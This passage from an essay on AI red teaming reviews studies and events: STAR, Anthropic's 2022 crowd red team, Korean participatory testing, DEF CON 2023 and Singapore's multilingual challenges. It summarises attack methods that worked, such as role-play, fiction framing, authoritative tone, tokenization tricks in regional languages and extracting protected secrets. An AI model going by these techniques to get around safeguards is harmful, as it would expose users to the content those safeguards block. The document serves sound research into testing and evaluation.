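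The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then listed as many solutions as they could. In one version, the devil's advocate really held the assigned view and the others knew it, but participants produced neither more solutions nor better ones than with the other devil's advocates. The results improved only when the dissent was sincere, even though the dissenter used the same words.

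Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their favourite option, and real disagreement helped more than a devil's advocate did. But Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate became less likely to stick with a losing investment, so a devil's advocate may be useful to a group that is already divided.

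Nemeth is sceptical of red teaming for the same reason, but the experiments apply to only part of the work. They measured how people think after hearing an argument. A tester who gets the shop's bot to reveal a stranger's address doesn't need to argue, because the transcript is proof whether or not the tester cares about privacy. Sincerity matters more when people disagree about the harm, such as whether a companion chatbot is bad for lonely teenagers. A youth worker who believes it is will probably make the developers think harder than an engineer assigned to object.

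The Catholic Church has tried both approaches. In 1983 it abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had called her a fraud, to argue against her, but decided that his argument was irrelevant.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft choose testers

Ahmad and colleagues, describing OpenAI's practice in 2024, write that the best mix of testers depends on the model and may vary by professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages. GPT-4 and DALL-E 3, for example, needed testers with different experience because OpenAI prioritised different risks for each. Scientists helped test how well the o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature had a range of voices and accents, and OpenAI also turned their recordings into tests of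 how well the model worked for different speakers.

This approach starts with the risks and then looks for people who understand them, which makes more sense than using the same demographic checklist for every product. But if the company leaves a risk off its list, it won't look for testers who understand that risk. Ahmad and colleagues expect recruitment to get harder as models improve, because testers will need to know more to judge how dangerous an answer is.

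Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft argue that software can't replace people in red teaming, because the work requires subject-matter expertise, cultural competence and emotional intelligence. By emotional intelligence they mean judging how a response might come across to different people, or whether it makes the tester uncomfortable. In some operations, testers played users who were grieving, wanted mental health advice or talked about harming themselves. Microsoft was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests, with examples of acceptable and risky replies. Guidelines let a few specialists help many testers, but they can cover only the situations the specialists thought of.

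Microsoft's evidence on cultural differences is more modest than its advice. It tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although the final stage of training had used only English, the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. These languages all have plenty of text online, and Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for languages with less. They also want testers to reconsider what counts as harmful in each culture, which translating prompts can't do.

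Both companies acknowledge that the work can hurt the people who do it. Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. A company that recruits people because they have suffered racist abuse is asking them to read more of it, so it owes them fair pay, psychological support and an easy way to stop.

### Who has done the work

Anthropic published one of the most detailed records of an actual red team. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They asked the recruits to make a chatbot "behave badly" and collected 38,961 attacks.

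Only 115 of the workers filled in a demographic survey. Of these, 94 were white, 10 were Black, 3 were Asian and 1 was Hispanic. About half were women. Nobody was under 25, and nearly two-thirds had a degree, roughly twice the national share. Because the survey was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues couldn't check whether people of different backgrounds found different harms.

About 50 people made some 80% of the attacks, so the make-up of the whole team may matter less than it seems. Some workers were also much better at the job than others. Workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template that asked for an insult, changing only the group it targeted and the insult's first letter.

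The team also had gaps in its expertise. Workers asked for instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine, but Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure they could tell a working method from nonsense. Nobody asked for malicious computer code, although the models' training data included some code. A few Anthropic staff who knew the models well found, through informal testing, that asking a model to play a malevolent character was a successful type of attack. It was missing from the workers' data, though a larger crowd might eventually have found it.

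Anthropic's exercise belongs to an early stage of AI red teaming. In February 2026, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reported on 22 people who create or reuse public collections of attack prompts. The participants lived in eight countries, but all had a background in computer science and 15 were PhD students. Some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none had red-teamed a language model with an expert from outside computer science.

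Their training seems to have influenced what they tested. Twenty of them treated red teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts. The other two, who specialised in language processing, treated it as detecting bad content in dialogue. Both studied conversations with several turns, but only one of the other twenty did. The sample is very small, but Bing Chat's failures in long conversations show why the choice matters.

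Living in different countries didn't guarantee different perspectives either. One participant in Israel had helped build a collection of prompts about social stigmas. His team kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States.

These interviews provide little evidence about red teams inside companies, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for people who had worked on public collections, and only three of the 16 people from industry whom they invited agreed to take part. Company teams may well include more specialists, as Microsoft's and OpenAI's accounts suggest. But public collections still matter because other researchers reuse them, and so adopt their creators' ideas of harm. One participant, for example, chose mostly prompts about illegal activities because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities.

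### Identity as a substitute for skill

Critics of diversity in hiring argue that identity is a poor substitute for skill, and much of the evidence so far supports them. Microsoft studied Tay with diverse groups of users but failed to anticipate the attack on it, and any competent tester could have found Lee Luda's insults. The differences between Anthropic's workers also suggest that a company could gain a lot just by finding the best attackers.

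The detection formula shows how much a company can lose by recruiting for the wrong characteristic. Suppose the shop worries that its bot might help a violent man find his former partner. Again with invented numbers, a tester who has escaped such a partner has a 0.3 chance of spotting the problem, and any other tester has a 0.01 chance. If one in four of the women who apply has had this experience, a team of nine testers without it and one woman chosen at random from the applicants will find the problem about 16% of the time. If the tenth tester is someone known to have had the experience, the figure is about 36%. A caseworker from a women's refuge might do just as well, and the shop wouldn't need to ask applicants about their private lives.

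The objection is weaker when the task is to recognise harm. Skill at getting past filters can be measured by counting successful attacks, but someone first has to decide which responses are harmful. If all the annotators miss the same coded insult, they will record the response as safe, however skilled the attackers were. Experiments are needed to find out how often a person's identity affects whether they recognise such harm.

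A company can select only for skills it knows it needs. It can't advertise for a fraud investigator until somebody has thought of fraud. Including people with different life experiences is a reasonable way to look for dangers that nobody has thought of, though it may not work. This is a reason to fill a few places this way after the team has covered the expertise, languages and attack skills needed for its threat model.

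## What experiments show about red teamers' backgrounds

A tester's background could affect which attacks they think of, how they judge the model's answers, or both. Google DeepMind's *STAR* study is the best evidence on this because it compared members of the groups the attacks targeted with non-members on both tasks. Background affected how testers judged the answers but had no clear effect on their attacks.

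### How STAR worked

In January 2024, 225 red teamers tried to make a chatbot break the rules of a content policy. Software wrote separate instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with up to five details:

- the rule to break;
- how hard to push, from low to high;
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment;
- the topic, which the red teamer usually chose before starting;
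- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target, such as women, Asian people or Black men.

The red teamers produced 8,360 conversations. Because the software combined the details at random, the researchers could look for patterns afterwards without paying for more tests. For example, they found that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, a pattern that separate tests for race and gender could have missed.

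Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged the ones about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, the annotators normally belonged to the targeted group. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations and gave a third rating.

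Matching annotators to groups meant that the researchers collected fewer attacks on non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because they couldn't recruit as many annotators from those groups as they wanted.

Members of the target group carried out half of the attacks on that group, and outsiders carried out the other half. The researchers also deliberately gave some conversations to out-group annotators. Both kinds of attacker used the same templates, which is important because Feffer and colleagues found that different instructions can lead to different results.

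### In-group and out-group annotators

The table gives the share of conversations that each kind of annotator judged to have definitely or probably broken the rule. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

| Rule | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
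| Both | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

The main text of *STAR* gives the last out-group figure as 30%, but its table gives 39%. If the figures for the separate rules are right, 30% is too low and 39% is slightly too low, because a combined rate has to lie between the separate ones. The separate figures are a better guide, and they show a clear difference only for hate speech.

The annotators' explanations suggest that in-group and out-group annotators noticed different things. In-group annotators more often objected when a conversation only alluded to their group, or when a stereotype sounded flattering. Out-group annotators seemed more likely to object when a user said something bigoted and the chatbot didn't challenge it. They were also more likely to cite a disclaimer or refusal as a reason for judging a conversation acceptable.

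The comparison has limits. Only 17% of these conversations had annotators of both kinds, so the two groups were mostly judging different conversations. Each annotator also rated many conversations, which a simple comparison of percentages doesn't account for, so a few unusually strict people could have had a large influence. The in-group annotators flagged more hate speech, but the conversations have no established correct labels, so this doesn't show that they were more accurate.

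### In-group and out-group attackers

In-group attackers got the chatbot to break at least one rule in 41% of their attempts, compared with 35% for out-group attackers. In-group attackers were less likely to get it to break the specific rule in their instructions (26% versus 29%). Neither difference was statistically significant.

STAR could have missed a real advantage of a few percentage points. The instructions may also have reduced that advantage by telling everyone which group to target, since an outsider might not have thought of that group otherwise. The researchers warn that such tight instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their knowledge. Still, STAR is evidence only that identity affects judgement, so a company can cite it as a reason to choose annotators from the groups at risk, but not as a reason to expect better attacks from them.

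### What real users complained about

The researchers also compared STAR with Anthropic's 2022 exercise, a public contest at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, and conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They used software to map the conversations by similarity of meaning and sorted them into 20 clusters. The table shows four of them.

| Theme | Flagged by users | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
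|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 954 | 52 | 20 | 16 |
| Image analysis and software | 426 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Gender and race bias | 65 | 1,013 | 140 | 45 |
| Help with malicious acts | 13 | 39 | 797 | 35 |
| All 20 clusters | 3,165 | 3,976 | 3,767 | 3,883 |

None of the three exercises fully overlapped with the users' complaints. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but less than 1% of the red teamers' conversations. This is partly due to practical limits, such as STAR's red teamers being unable to upload files. The complaints are also a poor guide to misuse, because a fraudster who gets a convincing message out of a chatbot has no reason to report it. The gap is more worrying for accidental harm. Red teamers in all three exercises were told to make a chatbot misbehave, and people with that task don't ask it for the everyday help most users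 want.

### Turning discrimination into attacks

STAR's red teamers followed instructions about whom to target, which limited how much they could use their own experience. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave participants more freedom. The team, mostly from the Korean university KAIST, recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. Many South Koreans look down on these universities and call them by the derogatory term *jibangdae*. Graduates can face prejudice when they look for a job or a partner.

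Each participant had 45 minutes to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce harmful content about people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Most found it difficult at first but improved quickly once an attack had worked.

Participants used their own experience mainly to come up with scenes for the chatbot. One participant worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents in competitive neighbourhoods wanted tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to play such a parent, who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then belittles the tutor to a friend on the phone. Other participants set their scenes at a job interview, where the candidate couldn't hide a regional accent, or before a blind date. Some also pressed further on a point when the chatbot's answer gave them the same unease as a real insult had.

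The researchers supplied much of the technique by giving participants templates for common methods, such as having the chatbot play a prejudiced character, which 37 of the attempts did. The participants contributed their knowledge of what a prejudiced parent or manager would actually say.

This makes it plausible that people who have experienced discrimination write more realistic attacks, but the study can't show that they write better ones. It had no comparison group of graduates from prestigious universities, who may well have heard such remarks from friends and relatives. The participants also judged their own success. One said that someone without the experience "can't ask deeper questions", but nobody tested this.

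The participants also often considered a chatbot complicit when it failed to challenge a biased remark, whereas in STAR outsiders were more likely to raise that objection. Insiders probably notice different things depending on the prejudice. Many Koreans regard the ranking of universities as a fair reward for effort, so a chatbot that treats the ranking as a fact of life may be repeating an idea that the targets of this prejudice want questioned.

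### What the work did to the participants

Kim and colleagues gave the participants psychological questionnaires before and after the task. They measured the size of each change with Cohen's *d*:

d = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The last two values in the table are calculated from the researchers' published test statistics.

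| Measure | Change | Size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | 0.27 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | 0.08 |

Kim and colleagues describe personal self-esteem as stable and suggest that participants may have protected themselves by treating the work as a contribution to others. They may be right, but the figures suggest a small fall in self-esteem, and a study of 20 people is usually too small to detect an effect of that size.

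Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers. One felt her heart pounding and accepted the chatbot's discriminatory statements instead of contesting them. Others felt shame or became anxious about their future. Several took the insults as evidence of what Koreans privately think, because the chatbot had learned from so many people's writing. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said. A participant whose attacks all failed was ashamed of having tried so hard to make ChatGPT call him inferior.

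Most participants nevertheless looked back on the session positively and were willing to do it again, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. They were proud of their successful attacks, had become more critical of what chatbots tell them, and felt they were protecting others like themselves. Some were relieved when a chatbot refused to insult them. The researchers therefore recommend counting good answers as achievements too, so that testers don't succeed only when the chatbot demeans them.

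It is unclear how much of the distress came from the participants' identity, because forty-five minutes of abuse might upset anyone and no outsiders did the same task for comparison. The researchers did not follow up with participants, so the effects may have faded by the next day or lasted for weeks. The risk could be greater in ordinary workplaces, because the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, let participants stop at any time on full pay, and had people trained in counselling psychology watch for distress.

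### How much identity explains

Research on annotators' identity predates both studies. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, of varied ages, genders and ethnic groups, to judge the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After removing 19 careless annotators, the researchers still had 104 judgements of every conversation. Safety projects at the time typically used three to five annotators per conversation, too few to compare groups.

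Earlier research found a great deal of disagreement among raters, and some demographic characteristics mattered more than others. Later studies have measured how much of the disagreement such characteristics explain. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 10 of 13 demographic and psychological traits helped predict how harmful a person would rate a prompt. Together they explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Differences between prompts accounted for most of the variation.

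*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) examines why some annotators are consistently stricter than others. Demographics improved predictions in all but two datasets, but accounted for only about 5% of the differences between annotators on average. A company that picks annotators by age, gender and ethnicity alone will therefore learn little about how strict each will be.

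These low percentages don't contradict STAR. Suppose equal numbers of in-group and out-group annotators flag hate speech at STAR's rates of 50% and 41%. The overall rate is 45.5%, and each group is 4.5 points away from it. For yes-or-no ratings, the share of the variation that group membership explains is:

0.045² ÷ (0.455 × 0.545) ≈ 0.008

This is less than 1%, yet in-group annotators would flag nine more conversations per hundred. Group membership can noticeably change the results of a large exercise, even though it barely predicts how one person will judge one conversation.

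Averages over many kinds of content may also hide the cases where identity matters most. A person's religion is unlikely to affect how they judge instructions for picking a lock, but it may well affect how they judge a joke about that religion. That is a reason to recruit a varied group and match its members to the content they judge, as the researchers did in STAR, instead of giving everyone the same work.

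### Doctors as red teamers

For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals, who wrote 376 prompts based on realistic cases. The researchers put these to four versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. About 20% of the responses were inappropriate. For 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5 answered acceptably but a newer version didn't, so even a better model needs retesting.

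Some of the failures could be spotted without medical training. GPT-3.5, for example, calculated that a pregnancy dating from 1 September would end on 30 November. Others became clear only from comparing responses that might look harmless individually. One version of ChatGPT invented a supportive family and a love of gardening for a white patient, while a Black patient with similar symptoms was divorced, lived alone and had loved playing basketball.

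*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a better example of an error that takes a clinician to catch. GPT-4o recommended a knee replacement for a 79-year-old woman whose pain ran down the back of her leg. The clinicians thought she probably had a trapped nerve or an inflamed bursa, neither of which a new knee would help, but the recommendation sounds reasonable to a layperson. In about two hours, 46 people in 12 groups, each with at least one clinical expert, found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers. Many of the failures did not recur when the researchers repeated the prompts two to four months later.

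Balazadeh and colleagues argue that clinicians can find failures that developers without clinical training may not recognise. The knee case makes this believable, but neither study included teams without clinicians for comparison. A fair test would give both kinds of team the same chatbot, instructions and time, and have independent doctors judge the results without knowing which team produced them.

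### Experts and generalists as judges

There is better evidence on experts as judges of a model's answers. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), different groups used the same questionnaire to look for bias in answers from Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. On a set of 240 questions, some ordinary and some designed to provoke bias, doctors reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings. Specialists in health equity, the study of unfair differences in people's health, reported it in 22.0%. Members of the public reported bias more often than either group.

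On another collection of questions, however, all designed to bring out bias, the doctors reported slightly more bias than the equity specialists, at 14.1% compared with 12.6%. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that doctors may look for biological explanations while equity specialists look for social ones. If so, each group will find more bias than the other in some kinds of answer.

Med-PaLM 2 repeated a known error, the false belief that Black and white people's skin differs in thickness. Only one of five doctors and one of five equity specialists flagged the answer.

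In DICES, the experts were Google safety staff, and they disagreed with the majority of public annotators on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. This doesn't prove that the public missed real harm, because the experts came from the staff who write the annotators' guidelines and may have been better only at applying Google's rules, not at recognising harm.

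Lay annotators have a weakness that a larger or more diverse group would share. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reanalyses the *PluriHarms* ratings and reports that prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording received ratings up to 100 points apart. The likely explanation is that people who can't assess the danger of a prompt, such as a question about nuclear reactors, react to how alarming it sounds.

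### When experts disagree

Experts don't always agree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to messages the researchers had written to imitate people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists all used a scoring guide they had practised with, but their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and many researchers consider 0.40 the minimum acceptable level. They disagreed most when rating responses about suicide and self-harm.

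Interviews showed that each of the three psychiatrists had a consistent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. A reply that immediately directs someone to a crisis line may look responsible to the first psychiatrist but off-putting to the second.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, got very different results. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations about mental health, with three clinicians rating each conversation, and their agreement was 0.77. The two studies used different statistics, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

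The scoring guides probably explain the difference in agreement between the two studies. Jafari and colleagues asked for ratings of safety and quality on five-point scales. Bentley and colleagues broke the task into 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Raters can agree on that more easily than on whether it was wise to ask. Bentley and colleagues also trained the clinicians beforehand and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations.

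That makes detailed guides useful for repeated tests, but they may only have moved the disagreement to the earlier decision that a good chatbot should ask. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and may have shared its approach. Jafari's second psychiatrist could probably apply the guide consistently and still think it rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Whose judgement should count

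Most projects settle disagreements by majority vote, which works badly when few people can recognise a harm. Suppose each annotator independently has a 20% chance of noticing a real error, like the one about skin, and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer. Majority voting then gives the following results.

| Rule for flagging an answer | Real errors flagged | Harmless answers flagged |
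|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 6% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 67% | 41% |

Five annotators deciding by majority vote catch fewer real errors than one would alone. Letting any annotator flag an answer catches most of them, but produces so many false alarms that somebody has to check every flag. Pfohl and colleagues saw the same trade-off in practice, with a higher reported rate of bias when one vote was enough than when they required a majority.

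STAR's use of arbitrators as a second check is a sensible compromise, because an annotator who noticed something can explain it. The arbitrators usually weighed both annotators' explanations instead of just picking a side. But they stepped in only when the ratings were far apart, so they never saw a harm that both annotators had missed. Some disputes also came from the rules, such as whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it. The company that wrote the rule has to answer that question itself.

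Who should settle a disagreement depends on what it is about. Whether a knee replacement would help is a question of fact, and a surgeon's opinion should outweigh any number of lay votes. But for questions such as whether a remark demeans Hispanic women, *STAR* argues that the people targeted have the most legitimate claim to judge. This is persuasive on grounds of fairness, though members of a group don't all agree. Annotators from outside the group should still be included, because in *STAR* they objected more often than in-group annotators when the chatbot left bigotry unchallenged.

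Some people at risk may not see themselves as victims. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), annotators from 30 demographic groups gave almost 32,000 ratings of AI-generated images, and on average they rated the images as less harmful to themselves than to others. A red team that asks annotators only whether a response offends them personally would miss harms they see to other people.

Disagreements over values, like the one between the psychiatrists, may have no correct answer. If one psychiatrist rates a reply 1 out of 5 and another rates it 5, the average is 3, which neither believes. Jafari and colleagues therefore want developers to keep the separate ratings and learn from them. A company still has to decide whether its chatbot should give that reply, but with the separate ratings it can at least see which clinical approach it is choosing and which it is rejecting.

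## Adding perspectives through public events, other languages and simulated users

Even a carefully chosen red team leaves out most of the people who will use a product. To hear from more of them, organisations have invited the public to attack their models and run exercises in many countries at once. Researchers have also used software to imitate people who were not recruited.

### The 2023 DEF CON exercise

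The best-known public exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, organised it. According to their announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with language models from eight developers over two and a half days. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports that SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states.

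Participants had 50 minutes at a computer, chose from 21 challenges and scored points when they succeeded. The challenges covered false information, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. Some people brought questions from their own lives, and CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes one that a company's own red team would be unlikely to think of. Carlos Moreno wanted to see how students in Oklahoma could use the chatbots to deal with disputes over the teaching of history, on which the state had just passed a law.

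The organisers found that the most successful attacks looked much like ordinary use. Asking a model to play a role or write a story often worked, as did speaking with authority, which could make the model agree with something false. They concluded that innocent users may do this by accident, because people tell chatbots about their preferences and circumstances, which they wouldn't tell a search engine. A customer who mentions to the garden shop's bot that she has mixed two cleaners for years might get agreement instead of a warning. When participants were aggressive, the models mostly matched their tone, and in a few cases calmed things down. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces these findings.

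The data can't show which company's model was safest. The organisers removed the developers' names, and the models were not comparable anyway, since some were research versions with little safety training and others had extra filters. The conversations were also short, averaging 9.4 messages including the models' replies, or about five questions, whereas Bing Chat's problems began at around 15 questions.

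The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) called the event proof that outside red teaming could work for AI on a large scale. The event did prove that thousands of people could take part. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the organisers' findings, went further in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, saying that public exercises capture more diverse perspectives than a typical professional red team. That is plausible, but people who go to a hacker conference don't represent the general public, and the students made up only about a tenth of the participants. The organisers' key findings don't compare the students' results with those of experienced hackers.

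Later events became more specialised. At DEF CON in 2024, participants practised reporting flaws in a single model instead of looking for one-off prompts that worked on several, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan (2025) and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest to make AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, misbehave in 44 specified ways. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, a rate of 3.4%. Prizes totalling $171,800 attract skilled attackers but are less likely to attract people with everyday questions, such as a teacher asking about history lessons.

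### What the public gets to test

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners and participants and observations of three public events. The researchers' main criticism is that the public only gets to test systems that companies have already built. Visitors can show that a chatbot gives bad advice to lonely teenagers, for example, but they can't question whether the company should offer teenagers a companion at all. The researchers also see the events as a form of public education, since people who have made a chatbot fail learn to use it more carefully. This benefit doesn't depend on the company reading the results.

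The interviewees disagreed about how much to tell participants. One liked how the DEF CON organisers listed the harms in advance, because a list makes it easier to check that everything on it gets tested. But he had noticed that people given a list fall back on it, even when the organisers encourage them to look further. Another objected that when a company tells a worker what counts as harmful, it "erases their own values", and then there is little point in having recruited people with different ones. A list suits a test of known harms, but it defeats the purpose of inviting outsiders to find new ones.

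Ordinary use is another gap in red teaming. One practitioner told the researchers, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." *STAR*'s comparison with users' complaints suggests that the DEF CON participants also failed to red-team for normal users.

Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge that began in July 2023, asked the public to find harmless-looking requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures, and to label the harm. To take an invented example, someone who asks for a picture of a man asleep beside a spilled bottle of tomato sauce might get what looks like a murder scene. A filter that checks requests for forbidden words would let this one through because it contains none. Singh and colleagues note in their history of public red teaming that the organisers later turned the challenge into an open method that other teams can use.

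Other events recruited people for what they knew. In the AI Democracy Projects, state and local election officials joined AI experts to compare five models' answers to the same questions about voting. They judged whether each answer was accurate, complete, biased or harmful. An election official can immediately spot a wrong registration deadline for their county that few hackers would notice. SeedAI and a local organisation, Black Tech Street, held an event in Tulsa's Greenwood District that combined red teaming with trying out AI in important areas of Black life. Such events are smaller than DEF CON, but the organisers have a better idea of what each participant might add.

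A playbook from UNESCO (2025), the UN's education and culture agency, is meant to help others run such events. It builds on the agency's work with Humane Intelligence, gives practical examples, and presents red teaming as an accessible way to expose stereotypes, bias and other harms. The guide makes it easier for a school or a women's group to hold its own exercise, but it can't make a company act on the results. Wider access also doesn't by itself show that the new participants find different problems.

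### Singapore's test of cultural bias

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has done more than most organisations to test models outside the West. In November 2024 it brought 54 experts from nine Asian countries to Singapore to look for cultural bias in four models. The experts came from fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. Humane Intelligence was again a partner. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) explains the method and results.

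Before the exercise, experts from each of the nine countries named the three kinds of bias that worried them most. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam all listed gender, but only India listed caste and only South Korea listed physical appearance. An American team working from a standard list of biases could easily have left out the last two. Local experts have blind spots too. No country chose disability or sexual orientation, although both were among the available categories. This may be because each country could choose only three, or because of which experts took part.

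The organisers told participants to act as ordinary users who meant no harm. Each person did one part of the exercise in English, using local names, hobbies and cultural references, and another in a regional language such as Thai or Hindi. Trained annotators then checked the responses that participants had flagged.

| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Responses they flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
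| Responses annotators accepted | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Share accepted | 60% | 61% |

The annotators accepted almost the same share of flagged responses from the invited experts as from the online participants. The experts flagged about 41 responses each, compared with 10 for the online participants, but the two groups worked under different conditions, so this doesn't show that the experts were better at red teaming.

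Questions that sounded flattering were especially likely to get a biased answer. When participants asked which city in China was the richest or which South Korean province had the prettiest people, the models named one. This fits *STAR*, where annotators from the targeted group more often objected to stereotypes that sounded like compliments. The models sometimes did better than expected. One model's answer reflected knowledge of the funeral rites of an indigenous group on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi.

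In IMDA's in-person event, 86.1% of the accepted responses took only a single prompt. IMDA presents this as a sign that bias is easy to elicit, but participants had a reason to avoid longer conversations. The scoring system rewarded single prompts because IMDA wanted to reuse them in automated tests.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted responses and English for 30.6%. IMDA suggests that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but acknowledges that participants' language skills affected the result. The percentages also don't account for how many attempts participants made in each language. If they made equal numbers of attempts, the success rate was much higher in regional languages, but if they made about 2.3 times as many attempts in regional languages as in English, the success rates were almost the same.

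### Failures that appeared in one language

The second Singapore challenge, in January 2026, made the comparison more directly. More than 80 people from 14 countries attacked seven simulated applications, each containing a secret it was supposed to protect. They had three hours, half for English and half for a regional language, with the same seven tasks in both. An attempt succeeded if the participant obtained the secret, so nobody had to judge whether a response was harmful. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded, by type of attack.

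| What the attacker did | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hid the aim in wording the application didn't recognise | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Changed how the text breaks up into the units a model processes | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Used local manners, social situations or an official tone | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Disguised the request as a legitimate task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

Attacks in the second row succeeded more than twice as often in regional languages as in English, the clearest difference in the table. Models split text into short pieces called tokens, and text in a language that is rare in the training data tends to split into less familiar pieces. An instruction to protect a secret may then work less reliably. Disguised tasks succeeded about equally often in both, and social attacks worked better in English. The result for social attacks is surprising because IMDA expected local customs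 to be a weak point in regional languages. Perhaps the models were trained on many more official-sounding commands in English and learned to follow them.

The averages don't show the large differences between languages. Vietnamese participants found a weakness so quickly that they finished the easy tasks within 30 minutes, but the same approach worked much less well on applications in other languages, including Malay. A Japanese participant obtained a secret with a very formal request that resembled an official instruction, but failed with a request of the same meaning in English. For the Singaporean participants, who worked in Malay, formal Malay translated from English worked less well than colloquial Malay.

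The Malay result matters for any company that tests other languages by translating its English prompts, as the garden shop might do for Polish. Translated attacks are likely to be stiff and formal, so a chatbot could refuse all of them and still comply when a customer makes a similar request in everyday language.

In IMDA's most striking example, a participant obtained an application's secret with one simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, after needing 58 attempts in English. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, adds that the English attempts took more than an hour. But the full report also shows a simple Khmer question that succeeded once and failed once, although only the secret text had changed, so a single quick success may depend a lot on luck. In another comparison, the requests differed in more than language, because the successful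 Khmer one was framed as a language lesson while the unsuccessful English one simply asked for hints.

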